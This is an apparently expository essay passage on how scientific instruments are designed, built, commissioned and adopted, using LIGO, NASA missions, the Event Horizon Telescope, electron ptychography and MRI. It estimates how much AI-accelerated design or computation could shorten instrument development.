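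The twenty-year gap exaggerates how long people struggled with the experiment. In the published version, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins says only that the repetition took "some years of effort". Once the visits began, success took about a year, including roughly three weeks of working side by side. Contact with Moscow may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported in July 1999 that it had repeated the result independently, using tungsten wire.

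### Learning to build a microscope, or buying one

In his 2011 book *Instrumental Community*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes how the scanning tunnelling microscope spread through a network of researchers who both competed and collaborated. Surface scientists at IBM and Bell Labs worked with microscopes in a very high vacuum. In California, Calvin Quate's group at Stanford and Paul Hansma's at Santa Barbara developed versions that worked in air or liquid. These groups were changing the instrument as well as learning to build it, so they were doing more than copying a skill from Zurich. Doubts about the first images may also have delayed other groups.

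Most later users of tunnelling microscopes did not need to learn how to build one. In 1987 Virgil Elings, a physicist at Santa Barbara, co-founded Digital Instruments, which sold them ready to use. A manufacturer can solve a problem once and build the solution into every copy, so the buyer of a laser, for example, doesn't have to know that the position of its capacitor matters.

A company that manufactures an instrument still has to acquire the skill to build it. Two Canadian firms bought the rights to make TEA lasers, and the laboratories that had developed the lasers supplied engineers' drawings and continuing advice. By 1974 only one of the firms' lasers had gone to a British laboratory, which bought it after failing to build its own. Commercial instruments save their users a great deal of trouble, but they can't help the first groups that try to repeat a result, because nobody is selling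 the instrument yet.

### Designs meant for strangers

Open hardware projects try to write down everything a builder needs. The physicist Richard Bowman and his colleagues developed the OpenFlexure microscope, an optical microscope with a mostly 3D-printed body. Anyone can download the design files and assembly instructions. The stage that moves the sample bends on thin printed plastic hinges, so the builder does not need a mechanic's skill to fit sliding metal parts together accurately.

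People outside the original team, including engineers in Tanzania, have built these microscopes. This is good evidence that files and instructions can convey much of a design, at least for a well-understood type of microscope. These cases don't show how often outsiders succeed, because people who give up have little reason to report it. Builders can also ask for help online, so a finished microscope doesn't always show that the instructions were enough. A fair test would give the same files to people with no access to the designers, count every attempt and check that each finished microscope meets the same resolution standard.

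Mark Wilson built a helium-neon laser at home from plans in *Scientific American*, but he is quoted in the Sci.Electronics.Repair FAQ as saying he could not have done it without a lot of help. A company donated the mirrors, and a local glass shop helped him cut and grind the ends of the tube. Experience with similar equipment may matter as much as the plans. A group at Oak Ridge in Tennessee built a helium-neon laser about six months after Bell Labs announced one, according to a member quoted in the same FAQ. The group's leader had already worked with a related device that also used a pair of facing mirrors.

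### What a camera could have caught

Better records would be useful because visits take up the time of the few people who know how to do the work. One inventor of the TEA laser calculated that he travelled 86,000 miles in the year after its announcement. His development programme stopped for a full year while he met the demand for talks and conference appearances.

Fuller instructions could have specified the length of the laser's lead, the accuracy its electrodes needed, and the thread and pumping time for the sapphire. These details are easy to state once somebody knows they matter. Photographs with a scale would have recorded the lead's length even before anyone knew it mattered. Video could show how Checkhov adjusted the clamp that gripped the thread, and a sensor might measure the force he used or the thickness of the grease.

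Recordings help less with deciding what to do next. One Glasgow physicist could tell from the ring of grease that there was probably too little, but he had learned this by comparing many rings with the measurements that followed. A newcomer could study labelled pictures of good and bad rings but would still have to practise making a good one. Adjusting the clamp also takes practice, because the right change depends on the last result. So far people have learned these skills by working with the apparatus, although that doesn't prove they could never be measured and written down.

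How long people keep trying to make an instrument work depends partly on what they know about earlier attempts. A physicist told Collins that lining up a helium-neon laser takes so long that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew it did. Collins therefore suggests that scientists publish how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it still takes. His hypothetical example is a result that first took 17 months and about 165 runs, and now takes about seven runs for each new sample. Someone who had read that would be less likely to give up after twenty runs.

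## Where do the years go when an instrument is developed?

The Glasgow physicists who spent three weeks hanging and rehanging one sapphire crystal were *commissioning* their apparatus, which means testing and repairing newly built equipment until it performs as intended. This part of developing an instrument can take years on a large project.

Development has four stages. In *design*, people decide what to build and work out whether it could succeed. In *fabrication*, they make or buy the parts and assemble them. The third stage is commissioning and *calibration*. Calibration establishes how the instrument's readings relate to the quantity measured, and with what error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high works but needs calibrating. In *adoption*, the last stage, people who did not build the instrument start to use it.

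Design takes longest when nobody knows which idea will work. Fabrication is slow when a part doesn't exist yet or only one supplier can make it. Commissioning is slow because large faults hide smaller ones, so a team often has to fix one before it can find the next. Adoption depends on whether other people can afford the instrument, learn to use it and trust its results.

The stages can overlap a good deal. A team can write its analysis software while a factory makes the detector. It can also order a part that takes a long time to make before finishing the rest of the design, at the risk of having to throw the part away. But the team can't track down the noise in the detector until the detector has been built.

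### LIGO, 1972 to 2015

LIGO has two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana. Each splits a laser beam, sends it down two arms 4 km long and compares the returning light. A passing gravitational wave makes one arm slightly longer and the other shorter. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), identified the fundamental sources of noise in such a detector and proposed a way to deal with each. Thorne and Weiss, in *A Brief History of LIGO*, date the completed invention to that work. LIGO made its first detection 43 years later. Most of the dates in the table are from LIGO's own chronology.

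| Period | Main work | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 to December 1989 | Theory, small prototypes, planning | About 17 |
| December 1989 to July 1994 | Approval, funding, choice of sites, engineering design | 4.6 |
| July 1994 to October 2000 | Construction and installation | 6.3 |
| October 2000 to March 2005 | Commissioning, with short searches | 4.4 |
| March 2005 to October 2010 | Long searches without a detection, while others prepared the upgrade | 5.6 |
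| October 2010 to September 2015 | Installing and commissioning the upgrade | 4.9 |

During the first 17 years, groups in Massachusetts, California, Germany and Scotland built small detectors to test the idea. The largest American one, at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), had arms 40 m long. According to another LIGO chronology, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for it in 1980, but it took until 1991 to measure movements as small as LIGO would need to. If Congress had paid for the full detectors in 1980, the physicists would have had to build them without that evidence.

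In October 2000 the team achieved "first lock" on one detector, meaning that the control system held its mirrors where laser light could build up between them. But the detectors were still far too noisy, and in 2002 their noise was nearly 700 times the level the team eventually reached. LIGO's physicists disagree about when they met their target. The chronology gives March 2005, LIGO's *Timeline* gives 2006, and Thorne and Weiss give 2010.

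The searches from 2005 to 2010 found nothing because the detectors could not detect events far enough away. A gravitational wave weakens in proportion to the distance it has travelled, so a detector with half the noise can detect the same event from twice as far away. It then covers eight times the volume of space (2³), so halving the noise increases the expected number of detections as much as running the detector for eight times as long. Thorne and Weiss expected a further threefold reduction in noise to produce about 30 times as many detections, close to the 27 (3³) that this rule gives.

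Thorne and Weiss also say that the jump from the prototypes to the upgraded detectors was too big to make in one step. As founders of the project, they have an interest in defending its plan, but the dates support their claim. The team installed an early version of the upgrade's vibration isolation in Louisiana in 2004, and a system for correcting the effects of heat on the mirrors in 2005, so it used the years without a detection partly to test technology for the next instrument.

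On 14 September 2015, shortly before their first official search, the upgraded LIGO detectors picked up the merger of two black holes. Commissioning had only brought their noise down to about three times the design level, but that was low enough for a discovery.

### Space instruments run late after the design review

Engineers can't easily repair an instrument in orbit, so NASA puts its projects through formal reviews before launch. At the *critical design review*, reviewers decide whether the design is stable enough to build. This review marks fairly clearly where design ends and fabrication begins.

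Bitten and Mahr, in *Instrument Schedule Delays*, compare planned and actual development times for NASA instruments. The instruments took an average of 42.6 months from the start of preliminary design to delivery, compared with a planned 32.2. The work before the critical design review took 20 months, about three more than planned, and the work after it took 22.6 months instead of 15.1. Nearly three-quarters of the delay came after the review.

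A delay counted under fabrication may come from a design mistake that stayed hidden until somebody built and tested the part, rather than from slow workshops. By then it is also harder to rearrange the work around the problem. Better design might have prevented some of those extra 7.5 months, but we can't tell how many from the averages.

Delays also vary widely. Bitten, Mahr and Freaner (2011), in *Instrument First, Spacecraft Second (IFSS)*, found that development took 33% longer than planned on average, and over 60% longer for about one instrument in seven. (Their graphs cover 64 instruments, but their text says 84.) A late instrument is expensive because the people building the rest of the mission have to wait for it. In three missions with instrument trouble, the total cost grew by about twice as much as the instrument cost did.

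They propose starting the instrument about two years before the rest of the mission. In their simulation of one Earth-observing satellite, an 18-month head start cut the average wait for the instrument from 12.4 months to 0.3, although the instrument itself took just as long to make.

NISAR, a radar satellite built by the United States and India, had several kinds of delay. According to *NASA* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office's annual audit of NASA's large projects, it was originally due to launch in September 2022 but launched 34 months late, in July 2025. The last three months of that delay were unrelated to the radar. Investigators needed them to make sure that the fault behind another Indian mission's launch failure would not affect NISAR's rocket. After the launch, NASA extended commissioning by two months, following a lapse in government funding, to finish a review.

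The size of a delay depends on which plan we compare it with. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) put that telescope 88 months behind schedule, with launch expected in October 2021, which implies a planned launch in June 2014. But *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch* reported that when NASA first approved the project, it expected to launch between 2007 and 2011. Against that original plan, the telescope was at least ten years late.

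Some projects launch ahead of schedule. IMAP, a probe that studies the solar wind, launched three months early in September 2025. The Roman Space Telescope followed in August 2026, although NASA had first scheduled it for 2027. According to Universe Today's *Roman Rises! Five Things to Know About NASA's New Space Telescope*, its two mirrors came from a cancelled spy satellite project, so NASA did not have to make them from scratch. Even with an early launch, Roman took more than a decade of work, according to NASA.

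Detectors can take nearly as long to develop as telescopes. *Enabling Discoveries* (Kurczynski and Milojević, 2020) reviews an NSF programme that funds new astronomical technology. The programme's largest active award in infrared astronomy was $7 million to develop a single detector, the HAWAII-4RG. The NSF made the award in the 2008 financial year, and it was still running in October 2016.

Some tests have a fixed length. NASA's new electric thrusters need 3.5 years of testing to show that they will last, and faster computers can't speed up the wear. But a less demanding requirement can help. Project officials told GAO that they expected a shorter delay if the thrusters went on a different spacecraft, which would run them for fewer hours.

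### An instrument on a laboratory bench

The scanning tunnelling microscope went through the same stages much faster. It took about two and a half years to design and build the instrument and get the first convincing signal, then another year and a half of commissioning to get the images of silicon atoms. Other groups needed more than two years after that to catch up.

We can't say how much of the first period was design, because the same few people designed, built, tested and rebuilt the microscope. When a part failed, they could change the drawing and the hardware together. A space project has to finalize its drawings before hundreds of people start making parts to fit them.

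Commissioning took a large share of the time even for an instrument that fit on a bench. The silicon images were delayed partly because the researchers had to learn how to prepare the surface, a problem separate from the microscope.

### Waiting for money and permission

Teams spent some of the time in these schedules waiting for a decision. LIGO's team submitted its construction proposal in December 1989, and Congress approved the first year's money nearly two years later, in autumn 1991. The NSF's governing board approved the upgrade in October 2004, but the project did not start until April 2008. Together these waits took a little over five years, about an eighth of the 43 years.

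Faster decisions would probably have saved less than that. During the first wait, the Caltech prototype reached the precision LIGO needed. During the second, the original detectors were still searching and occupied the buildings the upgrade would go into.

The lack of a single leader also delayed LIGO. In November 1986 an expert committee endorsed the science but told the NSF to consider a construction proposal only after LIGO had a single director. It got one in 1987, and the proposal followed two years later.

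Russell Young, who had tried to make a scanning microscope earlier, spent about three years waiting for permission and less than two building the instrument before his managers stopped the work.

Small grants also cause gaps in development. Kurczynski and Milojević point out that developing a technology takes longer than one grant lasts. One award might pay to demonstrate a principle, another for a prototype and a third for an instrument that collects data, and each can require a new application. The programme they studied held no competition in 2018, so anyone whose money ran out that year had to look for funding elsewhere or wait.

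Even an approved project may be cancelled or disrupted. In its 2026 budget request, the White House proposed cancelling 19 of NASA's 36 major projects. Congress largely kept the agency's funding level, but NASA lost nearly 22% of its civil servants during 2025, and 25 of the 36 projects reported effects from the cuts.

### From the builders to everyone else

Adoption often starts before a company has anything to sell. Eric von Hippel's *The Dominant Role of Users in the Scientific Instrument Innovation Process* (1976) examined 111 innovations in gas chromatographs, nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometers, ultraviolet spectrophotometers and electron microscopes. Users invented, built and first tried out about 80% of the innovations that significantly improved what the instrument could do. Manufacturers then made the design more reliable and easier to produce and operate, without changing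 how it worked.

Von Hippel chose innovations that companies had gone on to sell, so his study can't show how many home-made instruments never left the laboratory. Companies also sometimes do much of the development, as they did with PCR and the MinION. Still, his result explains why the first discovery can come before the first product. LIGO's physicists, for example, did not have to wait for anyone to adopt their detector. But adoption is necessary for the later discoveries made by people who could never have built the instrument.

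Once other laboratories can buy a good instrument, it may spread quickly. Yearly releases of cryo-EM structures doubled about every 19 months between 2013 and 2020, and roughly every three years from 2020 to 2025. These are counts of structures rather than laboratories, so some of the growth could have come from laboratories that already had a microscope and worked faster.

### What faster design would save

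Suppose that AI, or anything else, makes one part of a project faster. Let *p* be the share of the total time that this part takes, and *s* the number of times faster it becomes. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

When only part of a process gets faster, the total time is the time spent on the unchanged part plus the time the faster part still takes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

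Take an invented project that lasts ten years.

| Stage | Original plan | Design ten times faster | Other stages also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 years | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fabrication | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Calibration and commissioning | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Adoption | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| Overall speed-up | | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |

Design takes a fifth of the time, so *p* is 0.2. If design becomes ten times faster (*s* = 10), the formula gives an overall speedup of 1 / (0.8 + 0.02), or about 1.2, and the project finishes 1.8 years sooner. Even instant design would save only two years, while halving the other three stages would save four.

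NASA's averages look more promising. Work before the critical design review took 20 of the 42.6 months, so *p* is 0.47, and making that work ten times faster would speed up the instrument's development about 1.7 times. This is probably an overestimate, because NASA expects projects to finish developing new technology during this period, so some of those 20 months went to building and testing hardware. The 42.6 months also end at delivery, so they exclude attaching the instrument to a spacecraft, launching it and commissioning it in orbit.

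The formula assumes that the stages follow one another. When stages overlap, speeding up work that is not on the critical path does not bring the finish date forward. For example, if a team writes software while it waits for a detector to arrive, writing the software ten times faster may not finish the instrument any sooner.

### Building fewer prototypes

So far the calculation has treated fabrication as a single block that design can't affect. In practice people often build something, find out what is wrong with it and build it again. If each prototype has to wait for the results from the last, the total time is

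*T* = *n* × *t*

where *n* is the number of prototypes and *t* is the time each one takes.

Suppose the four years of fabrication in the invented project consist of eight prototypes at six months each. Each prototype takes one month to revise the design, three to make the parts and two to test them. If revising the design becomes ten times faster, each prototype takes 5.1 months and all eight take 40.8, which saves about seven months.

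Suppose instead that a good simulation lets the team skip five of the eight. This cuts the fabrication stage from four years to 18 months, even though each part takes as long to make and test as before. If the original design stage is also ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 1.5 + 2 + 2 = 5.7 years, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times.

How many prototypes a team can skip by using simulation depends on why the prototypes fail. Suppose seven of the eight prototypes failed, five because the lenses were the wrong shape and two because the glue cracked in the cold. A perfect simulation of the lenses would remove the need for the first five, but not the other two unless somebody had measured how the glue behaves and put that into the model. Binnig and Rohrer could have simulated their microscope in great detail and still been wrong about distances, because the ceramics moved the tip only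 half as far as the manufacturers said they would.

A team can also save time by building several prototypes at once. Eight prototypes in two batches of four would take 12 months instead of 48, as long as the designs within a batch don't depend on one another's results. This costs more per month, and the team may build prototypes that it would have ruled out after seeing the first one's results. It is a reasonable way to test altered proteins, since a biochemist can grow many side by side, but not an option for an instrument like LIGO, where one detector needs two 4 km arms and several years of construction.

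## Can computation turn existing hardware into a new instrument?

Researchers can sometimes use computation to get more from the hardware they have, without a better lens or a larger telescope. *Computational imaging* means calculating an image from measurements that are not themselves a picture. In cryo-EM, software does this by averaging many faint smudges. Radio astronomers and radiologists have gone further and made images from measurements with large gaps.

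### Working backwards from measurements

If we know what an object looks like and how an apparatus works, we can calculate what the apparatus will record. In an *inverse problem*, we have the recording and want to work out the object, and there may be more than one answer. For example, an apparatus might record only the total brightness of each row and each column in a picture with two rows of two pixels. If all four totals are 1, the two pixels on one diagonal could have brightness 1 and the others 0, or the reverse, or all four could have brightness 1/2.

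Choosing between them takes a *prior*, an assumption about what such objects usually look like. If we assume that brightness changes smoothly, we get the grey picture. If we assume that most objects have a few bright spots, we are left with the two diagonal pictures and no way to choose. Many algorithms give each candidate picture *x* a score and look for the lowest:

score(*x*) = misfit(*x*) + *w* × penalty(*x*)

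The misfit is the difference between the real measurements and those that *x* would produce. The penalty grows as *x* departs from the prior, and *w* sets the weight given to the prior. The misfit determines nearly all of the picture when there are plenty of good measurements, but when there are few, the prior can determine what the picture shows.

### A telescope the size of the Earth

Light passing near a black hole should form a bright ring around a dark centre. For the one in the galaxy M87, about 55 million light-years away, astronomers expected a ring no wider than an orange on the Moon would look from Earth. The smallest angle a telescope can resolve, in radians, is roughly the wavelength divided by the telescope's width:

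resolution ≈ λ / *D*

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links radio telescopes around the world and observes at a wavelength of 1.3 mm. Dividing that wavelength by the Earth's diameter, 12,742 km, gives a resolution of 1.02 × 10⁻¹⁰ radians, or 21 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond). The telescopes that observed M87 were at most about 10,900 km apart, the straight-line distance through the Earth between Hawaii and Spain, which gives 25 microarcseconds. Imaging software can do slightly better than this formula, and *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. II. Array and Instrumentation* (2019) puts the effective resolution at about 20 microarcseconds.

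Each pair of telescopes measures how strongly the image contains one pattern of stripes (the amplitude) and where the stripes lie (the phase). The farther apart the telescopes are, the narrower the stripes they measure. If astronomers could measure every pattern, they could add the stripes together to get the image. But only five of the six sites used in 2017 could see M87, and five sites make ten pairs. The Earth's rotation changes the angle of each pair during the night, which adds more patterns but still leaves large gaps.

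The air above each telescope also shifts the phases by an unknown amount. Suppose the errors at three telescopes are *a*, *b* and *c*. The errors for the three pairs are then *a* − *b*, *b* − *c* and *c* − *a*, which add up to zero, so astronomers can trust the sum of the three phases even when they can't trust any one of them. Ten pairs give ten phases but only six independent sums, so using only the sums loses some information.

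### Was the ring real?

According to the EHT's imaging paper, *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), any image from such data depends on assumptions. One is the field of view, the patch of sky in which the algorithm may place light. A wrong choice can create false structure in the image.

The astronomers split into four teams and worked for seven weeks without discussing their results, to avoid influencing one another. All four teams got a ring about 40 microarcseconds across that was brighter in the south, though its thickness and brightness varied substantially between teams. The collaboration then tried many settings of three imaging programs on simulated data from a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs, and chose settings that worked well across these shapes. A program that turned everything into a ring would have done badly on this test.

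These precautions did not convince everyone. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022), in *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole*, reanalysed the public data and found a bright core and a jet instead of a ring. They also produced a ring from simulated data of a single point. They attributed the EHT's ring to its narrow field of view and the gaps in its measurements.

The collaboration answered in June 2022 that four independent analyses had recovered the ring and that the critics had "a flawed understanding" of its data and methods. The critics replied in *Comments on "Imaging Reanalyses of EHT Data"* (2022) that the four analyses were not so independent. They wrote that one had started from a ring and two had used the EHT's own software or essentially its method. The fourth, by Carilli and Thyagarajan, gave a ring when it started from a ring or a disc, but not when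 it started from a single point.

That was a reasonable objection to the EHT's reply, but it did not show that the critics' own image was correct. Their follow-up, also called *The jet and resolved features of the central supermassive black hole* (2024), acknowledges that nobody else had observed the structure they found in the core. They had judged it valid only because it fitted the data better than the ring did, but very different images can fit well when the data have so many gaps.

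New observations helped more. In 2018 the Greenland Telescope joined the array and filled some gaps in its coverage, particularly in the north–south direction. According to *Origin of the ring ellipticity in the black hole images of M87* (2025), the ring appeared again, with a diameter of about 43 microarcseconds.

In *Independent interferometric observable confirms black hole shadow in M87*, Lai, Thyagarajan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data from 2017, 2018 and 2021. They trained a neural network on images unrelated to astronomy and gave it only combinations of measurements that errors at individual telescopes can't affect. The network needed no starting image. They found a ring 42.2 ± 1.5 microarcseconds wide, even with a field of view of 450 microarcseconds. The ring was sometimes less clear on nights with poorer data, which they think may explain the critics' result. Thyagarajan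 also co-wrote the earlier analysis in which the picture depended on the starting image.

The ring is probably real, but this reanalysis leaves some doubt because its widest field of view is still much narrower than the critics', and the training images also give the network a prior. Lai and colleagues say the ring's apparent thickness probably reflects the imaging method more than the black hole.

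The ring's diameter implies that the black hole has a mass of about 6.5 billion Suns. Earlier estimates had disagreed, with the motion of stars giving 6.6 billion and the motion of gas giving 3.5 billion.

### Sharper pictures than the lens can make

An electron microscope's lenses have flaws that blur the image. In *ptychography*, software forms the image instead. The microscopist moves a small beam across the specimen in overlapping steps and records the pattern of scattered electrons at each one. As in crystallography, the detector doesn't record the phases, but neighbouring patterns come partly from the same atoms. The software starts with a guess at the specimen's structure, calculates the patterns it should produce, corrects the guess using the recorded patterns, and repeats. A wrong set of phases would usually require the same atoms to look different in neighbouring patterns, so the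 overlap narrows the possible solutions, much as a prior does for the EHT.

Microscopes with corrected lenses had already reached a resolution slightly better than 0.5 Å in favourable specimens. Ptychography then reached 0.39 Å, but only in sheets a few atoms thick. In thicker specimens, electrons scatter more than once, which scrambles the pattern further.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Electron ptychography achieves atomic-resolution limits set by lattice vibrations*, dealt with this by treating a crystal 21 nm thick as 42 thin slices and calculating how the beam changed in each. Praseodymium atoms in their image had a total blur of 0.28 Å. Heat makes the atoms vibrate, which accounts for 0.23 Å. Independent blurs add as squares, so the microscope itself contributed

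√(0.28² − 0.23²) = 0.16 Å

By then, the atoms' own movement blurred the image more than the instrument did. Chen and colleagues also calculated that the method could locate a single foreign atom in all three dimensions, but they showed this only with simulated data.

### Shorter MRI scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner also measures stripe patterns, one line of measurements at a time. *Compressed sensing* saves time by skipping many of the lines. The lines are skipped irregularly, because skipping them at regular intervals would produce overlapping copies of the patient's anatomy in the image. Irregular skipping produces errors that look more like random noise, which is easier to remove. The algorithm can remove it because medical images, like photographs, compress well. It gives a higher penalty to images that would take more data to describe, and noisy images take much more.

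Scan time is roughly proportional to the number of lines measured, so measuring a quarter of them cuts an eight-minute scan to about two minutes. The practical gain depends on the part of the body and on how much error a radiologist can accept. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) says a fully sampled scan would take several hours, compared with a few minutes in practice. This rough comparison covers faster scanning in general, so we can't credit all of the speedup to compressed sensing.

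### When the prior invents detail

In the four-pixel picture, we could brighten both pixels on one diagonal and darken the other two by the same amount without changing any of the totals. Any algorithm working only from the totals would have to guess at such a change.

A tumour could be partly hidden in the same way. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026), researchers added, removed or replaced details in brain scans while leaving the simulated measurements almost unchanged. An algorithm that reconstructs the scan from those measurements can't reliably distinguish the two versions, so it will get at least one of them wrong. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) notes that reconstructions become more likely to miss real features and to add false ones as the scanner collects less data.

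Neural networks learn their priors from earlier scans, so their mistakes can look like ordinary anatomy. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) reports that some entries in a 2020 competition to reconstruct MRI scans from incomplete data contained brain structures that did not exist. It adds that a score for the whole image can miss such errors. A false spot 5 pixels square covers only 0.04% of an image 256 pixels square, so it barely changes the average.

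*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* reports that invisibly small changes to the input made learned methods invent detail. The researchers conclude that ordinary noise could easily do the same. Their experiment is weaker evidence for that, because they searched for the most damaging changes, which random noise will rarely match. Still, a doctor who sees a suspicious detail in a fast scan has good reason to measure some of the skipped lines before acting on it.

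### Quieting a detector that already existed

Software can also improve the measurements themselves. LIGO has to keep its mirrors aligned while the ground moves. A controller reads each mirror's angle and applies a small twist to correct it. Most of the movement it has to correct is below 3 Hz (cycles per second). Between 10 and 30 Hz, the sensor's readings are mostly noise, and a controller that responds to them shakes the mirror at frequencies where LIGO is trying to detect gravitational waves. But if the controller responds too weakly, the mirror drifts.

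Google DeepMind worked with researchers from LIGO and the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy on a method called Deep Loop Shaping. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network by trial and error to control a simulated mirror system. At each moment, the network received separate scores between 0 and 1 for keeping the mirror aligned and for staying quiet in particular frequency ranges. The researchers multiplied the scores so that the network could not make up for failing at one task by excelling at the others. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of about 0.08.

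Training on the real detector would have been impractical because a controller that pushes too hard can stop the detector working, and restarting it takes 30 to 90 minutes. The researchers therefore tested the network in simulation first, with varying conditions and sudden disturbances. They then let it control one mirror motion, the hardest to stabilise, at LIGO's Louisiana site in April, August and December 2024. These live tests totalled well over an hour.

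| Run | Data shown | Old controller's output at 10–30 Hz | Network's output | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 55 minutes | 0.68 | 0.16 | About 4 times |
| December 2024 | 12.5 minutes | 0.79 | 0.025 | About 32 times |

The outputs are in the control system's own units. The headline claim of a more than thirtyfold reduction comes from the shorter run, which used an improved network. In both runs the mirror stayed stable, but the alignment error was about three times as large as with the old controller.

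Buchli and colleagues measured the controller's output and calculated how much less noise it would add to the gravitational-wave signal. They did not show that LIGO could detect more distant events. Their estimate of how much further LIGO could detect events assumes that all such technical noise is removed, but this controller handles only one source. The network's output also varied more over time, which could cause false alarms in a more sensitive detector.

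The researchers compared the network with mathematically optimised conventional controllers only in simulation. Some of these controllers had similar predicted performance, but the researchers judged them too aggressive to use on LIGO. The test was a good result for a detector that engineers had been tuning for more than a decade, but an hour on one control loop is not enough to show the method is reliable.

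### What still had to be built

| Case | Hardware that already existed | Hardware added |
|---|---|---|
| Event Horizon Telescope | Most of the radio telescopes | Atomic clocks, fast recorders, new receivers, a system for combining dishes in Chile |
| Electron ptychography | Electron microscopes | A detector that records very bright and very faint parts of a pattern together |
| Compressed-sensing MRI | Hospital scanners | Little beyond computing power |
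| Deep Loop Shaping | LIGO's mirrors, sensors and control computers | None for the tests |

The EHT needed atomic clocks because its telescopes record separately, and astronomers line up the recordings afterwards. At the frequency they use, one wave lasts about 4.3 trillionths of a second. The hydrogen maser clocks they chose drift by only about 0.15 trillionths of a second in ten seconds, or 3% of a wave. The recorders had to store 32 billion bits a second in 2017, eight times the rate used for the first observations at this scale. The system in Chile made 37 dishes work as one telescope 73 metres wide, which let the smaller telescopes detect much fainter signals.

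Walter Hoppe proposed ptychography in the 1960s, but Chen and colleagues say that thick specimens and poor detectors severely limited its use in electron microscopes until recently. Direct electron detectors, which also transformed cryo-EM, helped revive it. Better software then made it possible to image thicker specimens, so neither advance would have been enough alone.

Instant analysis of the EHT's 2017 data would have saved at most two of the twelve years leading up to its image of the black hole in M87. In 2007 three telescopes resolved structure about the size of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. Observations of M87 in 2009 and 2012 detected something about 40 microarcseconds wide, but used too few pairs of telescopes to make an image. The full array observed M87 in April 2017, and the collaboration published the image in April 2019.

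## Can AI design a new instrument?

Deep Loop Shaping reduced noise in one part of LIGO but did not change the detector's layout. Other researchers have used software to design the layouts of gravitational-wave detectors, and in simulations some of these designs are several times as sensitive as a proposed successor to LIGO. Nobody appears to have built one, although physicists have built a few much smaller software-designed experiments.

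### How software searches for a design

People first choose the parts a design may use, set limits on each part and decide how to score the result. The software then proposes a design, simulates it, scores it, changes it and tries again, often millions of times. The program that makes the changes is called an *optimiser*. It may contain no neural network or language model, so "AI" is a loose name for some of this work.

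An optimiser can improve a design by following the slope of its score, which is how much the score changes as each setting changes. An ordinary simulator computes only the score, so to find the slope, the optimiser has to nudge each setting separately and run the simulator again. For a design with 169 settings, that means 170 runs before the first step. A *differentiable simulator* computes the slope for every setting along with the score, usually with about as much computing as a few runs.

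The slope helps only with settings that can change smoothly. A mirror can reflect 50% of the light or 50.1%, but the number of mirrors in a detector has to be a whole number. Choosing the parts and how to connect them requires another method.

The answer also depends on how much of the design the software is free to change. *Tuning* keeps a known layout and adjusts its numbers, such as the focal lengths of Galileo's two lenses. A *new layout* rearranges known parts, as when telescope makers replaced the front lens with a curved mirror. A *new principle* uses a physical effect that nobody had used for that kind of measurement, such as tunnelling in the scanning tunnelling microscope.

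### Gravitational-wave detectors from a grid of mirrors

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, preprint 2023, journal version 2025) searches for new layouts. LIGO divides its laser light with a *beam splitter*, a partly reflecting mirror. The preprint counts the ways to connect one laser and two light detectors through mirrors and beam splitters. Three such parts allow 3,420 layouts, five allow about 2.6 million and eight allow more than a billion. Many of these would be useless or equivalent to others, but nobody could check them one at a time, because each has its own distances, reflectivities and laser power to tune.

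The researchers started with a grid that contains a great many layouts, so they didn't have to choose between them. Each cell has a beam splitter or a one-way optical device surrounded by four mirrors, and light enters from the edges. A mirror that lets nearly all the light through has almost no effect, so the optimiser can remove a mirror by gradually making it more transparent. This lets it move smoothly from one layout to another. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings, and a five-by-five grid has 463.

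The researchers limited the search to hardware that seemed feasible. No light path could be longer than 4 km, the length of LIGO's arms. A design lost points if any part reflected more than 3.5 megawatts of light or transmitted more than 2 kilowatts. The software started from thousands of grids, improved 1,000 of them in parallel and returned more often to the promising ones. It used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or 171 years on one processor. The designs changed little for long periods, then improved quickly when the software found a new technique.

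Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, the proposed successor to LIGO. They first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, to separate the benefit of a better layout from that of better settings.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity over tuned Voyager | Over original Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
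| Black holes left by the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 | 9.0 |

At 10 to 30 Hz, tuning seems to have mattered more than the new layout. Tuning accounts for a factor of roughly 4.3 (9.5 / 2.2) and the layout for a factor of 2.2. This split is approximate because the two largest gains may occur at different frequencies.

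The largest gains also overstate the benefit across a whole frequency band. On average, the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as tuned Voyager. For neutron-star mergers the average gain is 4.1 times, which might mean about 69 times as many detections (4.1³) by the same cube rule as for LIGO's upgrade.

These comparisons leave out *thermal noise*, which comes from the random motion of atoms, mainly in the mirrors' coatings. The researchers calculated it for simplified versions of three designs and found it unacceptably high in those with very short light paths. They searched again with the minimum path raised from 10 cm to 5 m. Even then, the general-purpose design would need better coatings to reach its full sensitivity at low frequencies.

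### What the designs turned out to be

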